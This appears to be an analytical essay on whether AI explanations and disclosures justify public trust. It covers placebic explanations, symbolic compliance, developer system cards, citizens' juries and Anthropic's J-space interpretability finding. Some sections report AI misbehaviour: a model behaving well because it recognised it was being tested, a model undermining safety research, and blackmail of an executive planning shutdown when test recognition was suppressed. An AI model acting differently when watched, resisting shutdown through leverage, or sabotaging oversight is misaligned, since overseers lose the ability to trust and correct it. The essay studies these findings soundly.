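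Valerie Folkes repeated parts of the experiment in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) and got a different result. People were less willing to agree when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. In a 2018 trial that Irrational Labs describes, researchers texted teenagers to remind them to wear a motion sensor. Adding a reason, such as "because your participation is precious", had no measurable effect.

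Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to algorithms in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother. Ten got no explanations. Ten got nearly empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read how the app supposedly used the details. Both groups that got explanations reported more trust than the group that got none, and their typical ratings were similar.

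The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. The explanations meant to be empty also had some content. One included the claim that users would get the best result by following the recommendation, and some users gave this as their reason for choosing the salad.

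*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a larger experiment that separated satisfaction from understanding. In it, 189 people were asked to choose the best age for hypothetical retirees to claim a US state pension. After each practice question, one group got a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later to receive higher monthly payments. Another group got an empty explanation, for example that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". A third saw only the right answer.

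In a later test without help, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 for those who had received empty ones and 2.9 for those who had received none. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty. Empty explanations did not make people happier with the practice session than no explanations did, so the study doesn't show that people prefer just any explanation to none.

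Poor explanations can reduce trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) reports an experiment on predicting Eurovision winners in which fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

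Language models may also respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. Well-written explanations made the models more confident but no more accurate, and a control experiment indicated that the presence of the text mattered more than its content. Explanations also made the models less likely to notice that forecasts based on unusual data were unreliable. These results are weak evidence about people, but they are a reason for caution about having an AI system review explanations for a regulator.

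The experiments show that people sometimes can't tell an empty explanation from a real one, but not that every explanation will win their trust. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation, just as drug trials compare a medicine with a placebo. A regulator could ask for the same comparison from a company that cites satisfied users as evidence that its explanations work.

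### Trust enforcement and trust empowerment

A company can mislead people with explanations that are true. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 percent of billing questions correctly but only 60 percent of tax questions. If the company advertises only the first figure, more people will trust the chatbot. If it publishes both, people can use it for billing questions and ask an accountant about taxes.

Atf and Lewis use Dwyer's terms for these two approaches. Trust enforcement means selecting information to make people trust a system. Trust empowerment means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide how much to trust the system.

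A user who received thousands of pages containing everything the company knows would be no better able to decide, so "all the relevant information" must mean something narrower. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) offers a more useful standard, verifiable disclosure, which it defines as material that makes it as easy as possible for users to check an answer themselves. It argues that companies have an incentive to invest instead in cues such as fluency and confidence, because these also increase use. The argument rests on a theoretical model rather than data about companies, but its prediction is plausible wherever users can't easily tell these cues from verifiable disclosure.

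An organisation's goal for its explanations can reveal which approach it is taking. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a large programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Atf and Lewis quote its aim as helping users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, but Afroogh and colleagues describe its primary objective as user trust. If the goal is trust, whether or not it is appropriate, an explanation that persuaded people to rely on a bad system would count as a success.

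There is a reasonable case for trust enforcement when a system is reliable and people distrust it for bad reasons, since persuading them could leave them better off. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, for example, supporting explanations improved the decisions of people whose trust was low. But those researchers knew how often the AI was right and had no product to sell. A customer can't tell whether a company is correcting unreasonable doubts or suppressing reasonable ones, because the reassuring message would be the same.

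### Complying in form only

Laws that require explanations can also lead to what sociologists call symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible form of a rule while its work continues much as before. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often set up formal structures because outsiders expect them, and keep those structures separate from their daily work.

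Lauren Edelman applied this idea to US civil rights law in 1992. The law banned discrimination at work but was vague about what employers had to do to comply. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote policies, which showed that they were paying attention to the law whether or not they hired more fairly. Edelman and colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted these offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining whether they worked.

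Investors can make the same mistake. In 1998, James Westphal and Edward Zajac reported that shareholders reacted favourably when companies adopted incentive plans meant to align executives' interests with theirs, even if the companies never carried out the plans.

The AI Act's loosely worded duty to describe a system's "general logic" carries a similar risk. A provider could file a well-presented document that its engineers never use. If inspectors check only that the document exists, a provider that studied its system carefully gets no advantage over one that did not.

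Companies and individuals can comply symbolically without meaning to deceive anyone. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) examines a social media feed on which people disclosed how they had used AI in their posts. One person completed the form by selecting "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images, so the answer could not have been true. The researchers found no proof of deliberate deception in such records, but they warn that rewarding effort or completeness in disclosures could favour persuasive accounts over reliable ones.

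Symbolic structures can still do some good, since an office a company creates for show may hire people who take the job seriously. A regulator can check whether they do by asking what the paperwork has changed. A bank that takes its explanations seriously should be able to name a model it corrected or withdrew because of one.

### Developers that publish bad news

The strongest counterexample to this sceptical view is that developers sometimes publish findings that reflect badly on their own models. A company that cared only about appearances would presumably withhold them. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested, and later withdrew its reassuring explanation of the attack by Mythos 5.

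The Norwegian research centre Simula examined another case in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's card included a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. The card also reported that the model and its safeguards had become worse at handling the risk of self-harm and at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in a model's input.

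Publishing unfavorable findings can drive away a developer's customers, give critics material and attract regulators. It should hurt an untrustworthy developer more, since that developer probably has worse things to reveal. By the logic of Spence's model, a developer that regularly publishes bad news therefore gives people some reason to trust it.

But not all bad news hurts a developer equally. Reporting that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises how capable it is, so it is weaker evidence of honesty than reporting that the model undermines safety research. A developer can also gain from a small admission. *Unspectacular Feed* gives the example of someone who discloses that they removed a minor object from a picture but not that AI generated the whole picture. The admission makes them look honest and draws attention away from what they are hiding.

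Developers also decide how prominently to present a finding. Simula says that Anthropic reported the safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and calls this the clearest sign that the card presented the model as better than the evidence showed. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and it credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google do about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into the training data. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card.

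A company can publish a policy without telling users when it is applied to them. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that Anthropic would silently degrade the model's behaviour if a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop advanced language models. Even a user who had read the card could not tell whether this safeguard had caused a poor answer.

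Selection is hardest to detect when developers choose which tests to run and report. In the invented example, an untrustworthy developer passes the outside test 20 percent of the time. If developers can take five independent tests like this and publish only a pass, an untrustworthy one will pass at least one test 67 percent of the time. A published pass then raises belief that the developer is trustworthy from 80 percent to only about 86 percent, instead of 95.

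The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods, buyers will assume the worst about any seller who stays silent. Every seller except the worst then has a reason to disclose, so companies should find it hard to hide bad results. But this works only if buyers know that the seller has the information. A developer that never ran a revealing test has nothing to disclose, and outsiders usually can't tell it apart from one that ran the test and kept the result private.

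Publishing bad news is therefore real but limited evidence of honesty. It shows that the developer was willing to reveal these findings, but it gives readers much less information about what the developer chose not to look for.

### Four conditions for an informative explanation

An explanation gives people who can't check it themselves a good reason to trust if it meets four conditions:

1. **It is falsifiable.** The explanation has to rule something out. "We take safety seriously" is compatible with almost any behaviour, whereas "the model never uses an applicant's address" is false if changing the address changes a decision.
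2. **Others check it.** Someone whom the developer doesn't control has to be able to test the claim and publish the result.
3. **It can come out badly.** An untrustworthy developer must have a substantial chance of failing the check, and a failure must become public. If everyone passes, or developers can hide their failures, a pass means little.
4. **It has a consequence.** A developer that fails or makes a false claim has to lose something it values, such as money or permission to sell the system.

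Lenders' explanations could meet all four conditions. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debt had been €5,000 lower, and the law requires it to approve the loan if the applicant reduces their debt by that amount within six months and nothing else changes. A court can check the statement. A lender that invented its reasons would have to make loans it did not want to make, while an honest one would lose almost nothing. The applicant could then rely on the explanation without understanding the model.

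Anthropic's experiment on Sonnet 4.5 met only some of the conditions. The claim that suppressing the model's recognition of tests leads to misconduct is falsifiable, and the experiment could have produced a result unfavorable to the company, as it did. But there is no public record of outsiders repeating it, and Anthropic had not committed to act if the rate of misconduct was too high.

Regulators have to be careful about how they respond to bad findings, because a developer that risks losing permission to sell a model whenever it publishes one has a reason to stop looking. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots' mistakes. Since the 1970s, US pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation have generally been able to avoid a penalty for it, because the authorities would rather learn about the mistake. An AI regulator could likewise make certain tests compulsory, respond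 to bad results by requiring repairs or delaying a release, and reserve its harshest penalties for developers that hide results or skip the tests.

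## What the public wants to know, and how it deliberates

The fifth premise is that public trust can respond to evidence about a model's internals. Few people will read a system card, and fewer could tell whether an experiment in it was sound. For the premise to hold, the evidence has to reach people in a form they can judge, and unfavorable evidence has to make them trust the system less. A company or government that only wants more trust may see this loss of trust as a failure.

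### Trust in the right places

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *What we don't understand about trust* (2013) that more trust is "a stupid aim", because sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't. The victims of a fraudulent investment scheme, for example, would have been better off with less trust.

O'Neill had already argued against relying on disclosure in her BBC radio lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002). She points out that people need trust only where they have no guarantees. To place it well, they need information and a way to judge it, and publishing more documents provides only the information. Large amounts of unsorted material can add to the confusion. People who know that their words will become public may also write evasively, as employers do in references. O'Neill considers deception more damaging to trust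 than secrecy, and much disclosure does nothing to prevent deception.

O'Neill thinks it helps to be able to trace a specific claim to a specific source and check how reliable that source is. A shopper can do this with a market trader because rotten apples are easy to recognise, but a chatbot's users can't do it with a claim about activations. For such cases, she says organisations should give their account to independent people who have enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. The public then has to decide whether to trust those people, which she accepts because every system of checks depends on trust at some point. But a checker's record may be easier to judge than a model's internals, since anyone can ask who pays the checker and whether it has ever reported something the payer disliked.

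O'Neill's lectures also attacked the detailed targets and records that governments impose on schools, hospitals and police. The presenter of BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002), a former inspector, defended this culture of accountability. Records that look excessive can reveal an unexpected fault, such as the gap METR learned of in Anthropic's scan of its training environments.

O'Neill's evidence also has a problem. She argues that disclosure has failed because people reported less trust in the same years that institutions became more open. But she also argues that such reports show little about whom people really trust, since those who tell pollsters they distrust the police still call them in an emergency. If the polls are unreliable, they can't show that disclosure failed. Her main point, that information people can't check gives them little reason to trust, doesn't depend on the polls.

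### Seeing a system and holding someone to account

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make the related argument that seeing inside an algorithmic system does not always enable people to understand and govern it. They describe ten limitations of transparency. For example, information achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to act on it, an organisation can hide what matters by releasing too much, and a system may change after somebody has examined it. They want people to look at the organisations and people who build and use a system, as well as inside it.

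A lender could publish a complete and correct account of its model and still not have to answer objections from an applicant it rejected. *Transparent to whom?* adds that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience, which in this case would be someone able and willing to challenge the lender.

Few supporters of interpretability claim that seeing inside a model is enough, but it can be a necessary step. The Austrian customer CK could dispute the credit agency's statement about "equal weighting" only because she could compare it with her score. But researchers caught Volkswagen without examining its software. Regulators with a right to inspect a model's internals also need the power to demand a repair, and that power may be useful even without inspection.

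### What two citizens' juries chose

A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears from experts for several days before it votes. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, who met for five days and received £500. They considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate.

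The jurors chose between three imaginary systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions. The second was as accurate as a human expert and could show which factors mattered, but not how. The third was more accurate than a human expert but explained almost nothing. They voted on four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding how to deal with offenders.

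| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate | Called an explanation fairly or very important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

*Number of jurors, out of 36.*

In the medical cases, nearly all jurors chose accuracy. They thought patients mainly needed to know that they had been matched with a kidney, and one compared an explanation to telling a lottery winner the order in which the balls came up. In recruitment, they saw less value in accuracy because there might not be a single best candidate, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they doubted that a machine could judge someone's potential to reoffend. They also thought an explanation could help people notice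 bias and give offenders something to work on.

These reasons help a policymaker more than a general finding that people "want transparency". Jurors wanted explanations when someone could use them, for example to correct a bias, challenge a decision or make a better application. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set different rules for different fields instead of granting a right to an explanation in all circumstances. The juries informed guidance by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute.

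The medical and non-medical votes are not strictly comparable. The witnesses in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, who would gain from accuracy. In the other cases, the witnesses were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff, rather than rejected applicants or offenders. The organisers also invented the accuracy figures and made the trade-off the same in every case. With tabular data, a readable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one, so a recruiter may not have to choose between accuracy and readability.

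### What people say in surveys, and what they do

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, put similar questions to 2,475 people in the US and UK, without the five days of discussion. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the importance of explainable AI at about 3.7 on average across 20 uses. They thought explainability mattered most for uses such as parole decisions and least for organising photographs. In an experiment that varied the stakes of the same decision, high stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points. Ratings stayed high whether the AI was 60 or 90 percent accurate.

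The researchers then had people use a slider to choose between accuracy and explainability. One end represented an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable, and the other represented the reverse. On average, people preferred accuracy, especially when the stakes were high, even though that was also when they most wanted an explanation.

This preference was modest. In the largest study, with 1,344 participants, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) from the midpoint towards accuracy. Higher stakes had an even smaller effect. The slider also favoured accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains itself. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of "mistakes" may have pushed people towards it.

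The survey and jury findings seem to conflict on serious decisions, since the jurors wanted more explanation in criminal justice, where the stakes are high. One possible reason is that none of the five uses in the survey's trade-off questions involved crime. Another is that the jurors had time to ask where the data came from. Neither study can show which reason is right, but a regulator shouldn't take the survey's result for vaccines or hiring as the public's view of AI in the courts.

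More recent surveys suggest that many people want someone else to check AI systems for them. In a 2025 survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent about two years earlier. Eighty-eight percent thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. This fits O'Neill's account and implies a larger role for regulators than for explanations.

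People's behavior toward AI can differ from what they say about it. Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. In the survey, 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66 percent of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. Conversely, Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided an opaque system for recommending jokes even though they knew it was more accurate than humans.

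O'Neill would treat only some of this behaviour as evidence of trust. People who dislike tap water can buy bottled water, so drinking from the tap is some evidence that they trust it. Employees may have no alternative to the chatbot their company has installed, so using it may not show trust. User ratings are a poor guide to whether to trust a chatbot. In a footnote to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), a later lecture, O'Neill says that consumer rankings help people place trust only if a representative sample has rated a standardised product. Chatbots change between versions and are better at some tasks than others, so a high average rating is little evidence that a particular answer is reliable.

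### How a finding about Claude reached the public

In July 2026, Anthropic published a finding about model internals that attracted unusual attention. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes a technique called the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the technique finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to write that word later. The researchers call the collection of these patterns the J-space. Applying the lens while the model processes a text produces a list of words, many of which appear in neither the text nor the model's answer.

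Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active before the model answered "8". When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered "6". When they deleted the most active J-space patterns, the model still wrote fluently but lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. The patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

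Anthropic also used the lens on a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before the model had written anything. The unmodified model never attempted blackmail in this test, but it sometimes did when the researchers switched off the patterns linked to recognising a test. This agrees with the earlier suppression experiments on the same model.

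The researchers compared the J-space with a theory of human consciousness, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems through a shared "workspace". They claimed that the J-space works similarly, because the model can report its contents and reason with them. They took no position on whether the model has experiences, and Anthropic said in its summary that the experiments do not show that it does. Anthropic also called the lens an imperfect method that can find only concepts corresponding to a single token (a word or part of a word).

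Much of the press coverage focused on questions about Claude's mind. Heaven (2026), in MIT Technology Review, had a fairly restrained headline, *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts*. The article's opening called the technique Anthropic's "clearest glimpse yet" inside language models and said the findings ranged from the mundane to the unnerving. According to a summary by NeuronFeed, experts cautioned against reading too much into the findings. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) said that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels anything, but presented the finding as material people could use in the debate about machine consciousness.

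Other headlines went further, though Tahir (2026), *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*, put "mind" in quotation marks. Tom's Guide wrote that the AI had "created its own brain space". The title of a Chinese article, 量子位's *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意识」*, means that a piece of "consciousness" has grown in Claude's brain too. Its summary made the opposite mistake, reporting that Anthropic had said real AI consciousness was still far off, when Anthropic had left that question open.

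By August, both admirers and critics had often taken Anthropic to be claiming that its models are conscious, according to *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026). *J-Space* (2026), a sceptical article on Hugging Face's website, remarked that researchers seemed to have announced several times before that they could read a model's mind. Both journalists and Anthropic contributed to the confusion. Anthropic's summary says that the J-space reveals "what Claude is thinking but not saying" and refers throughout to Claude's thoughts.

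Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment. Their responses, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), are more specific than the headlines. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, called the finding a landmark but listed several differences from the brain, including that the model has no body or lasting memory of events and largely lacks the loops of activity that sustain a conscious thought in people. Four researchers on AI consciousness found the case for a workspace "not conclusive", but thought the results should modestly raise the estimated chance that language models have experiences.

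Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, and was convinced that models store intermediate steps in something like a working memory. He expected the lens to help auditors decide what to investigate, but he did not expect it to flag everything important, and he expected many false positives.

Nanda's assessment matters more than the debate about consciousness to someone deciding whether to rely on Claude. It means that a worrying word in the J-space is a reason to investigate, but nobody should be reassured by finding none. None of the headlines mentioned this, or that a model had behaved worse when it no longer recognised a test. The introduction to Bergmann's article suggested that the research lets people understand when they can trust language models, which is far more than Nanda thinks the lens can do.

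### Who could check on the public's behalf

Somebody has to translate such findings without changing their meaning. The University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* describes a framework for assessing how easily people can understand an explanation separately from how accurate it is. An intermediary can make an explanation easier to understand but less accurate.

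A regulator is the obvious intermediary, because it can demand evidence and act on it. The public then needs to know only the decision and the regulator's record. But officials may reassure people to prevent a panic or protect an industry. During Britain's epidemic of "mad cow disease", ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister was photographed offering his young daughter a burger. In 1996, the government announced that the disease had probably infected people. A public inquiry later found that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake that left people feeling betrayed. An AI regulator that called a model "safe" after a clean audit would run the same risk, because a clean audit is much weaker evidence of safety than an alarming one is of danger.

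Expert panels can explain what a finding does and doesn't establish, as the J-space commentaries did. Dehaene and Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic before publication, and its researchers added analyses partly in response. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and a developer that expected criticism could pick friendlier experts. Nanda's replication also used a different company's model. A regulator could avoid both problems by choosing the panel itself and giving it access to the model in question, and it could publish any dissenting opinions.

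Journalists reach a wide audience and can report what a developer would rather leave out. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) told Axios readers that AI companies, under very light federal regulation, decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour. Readers can use that to judge a company's claims without knowing any mathematics. But the same article repeats Google DeepMind's description of its interpretability tools as "a microscope" that lets researchers see what models are "thinking about". The comparison suggests that researchers observe a model's thoughts directly, although the labels on features are guesses. A reporter with a day to cover a book-length paper will usually depend on the developer for such comparisons.

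Citizens' assemblies, which are usually larger than juries, let ordinary people question experts directly. In 2024, Belgium's foreign ministry brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI policy. Such assemblies come closest to O'Neill's idea of active inquiry, but only for the few people who take part. Governments can ignore the recommendations, and organisers can steer the result through their choice of witnesses and materials. An independent panel checked the UK juries' materials for bias, but the juries still heard from different kinds of witnesses in different cases.

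A citizens' assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable, for example what rate of misconduct is too high when researchers suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Experts can estimate the actual rate and its likely consequences, but they have no special authority over how much danger other people should have to accept. An assembly would be badly placed to decide whether a circuit diagram accurately represents a model's computation, because specialists disagree about this.

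### When candour lowers trust

People may trust intermediaries and developers less for being honest about a system's faults. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted teachers, job applicants, designers and others less if they disclosed using AI in their work than if they disclosed nothing. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

These experiments concern people who use AI. Research on vaccines offers a closer comparison to a developer that discloses a flaw in its model. In 2021, Petersen and colleagues reported experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openly describing the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered their trust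 in the authorities. If AI is similar, disclosing a model's flaws could reduce trust in the model while increasing trust in whoever reports them. However, this may not hold for a company with a product to sell, as opposed to a health authority.

People can be wrong to lose trust in an AI system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make errors often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had seen the human make more errors. A report that a model misbehaved in 1 percent of tests could likewise drive people to a competitor that never ran the tests. Requiring every developer to run them would reduce this risk, especially if the regulator published the results side by side.

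In other cases, trust should fall. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95 percent of billing questions but only 60 percent of tax questions, while its users expect 85 percent on both and act on whatever it tells them. If they ask 1,000 questions of each kind, they act on 50 wrong answers about billing and 400 about tax. The company then publishes the true figures, and users start taking their tax questions to an accountant. Their average confidence in the chatbot falls from 85 to 77.5 percent, but they now act on only 50 of its wrong answers instead of 450.

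A survey that measured only average trust would make this disclosure look like a failure. To test the fifth premise, researchers could give people accurate reports on the internals of two models, one sound and one with a planted flaw, and measure trust in each before and after. If the reports raised trust in both models equally, they would not be helping people tell the sound model from the flawed one. If trust fell only in the flawed model, the public would be responding to the evidence. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a regulator's summary, a panel's commentary and a newspaper article in place of the original report, to find out which of them still lead people to trust the two models differently.
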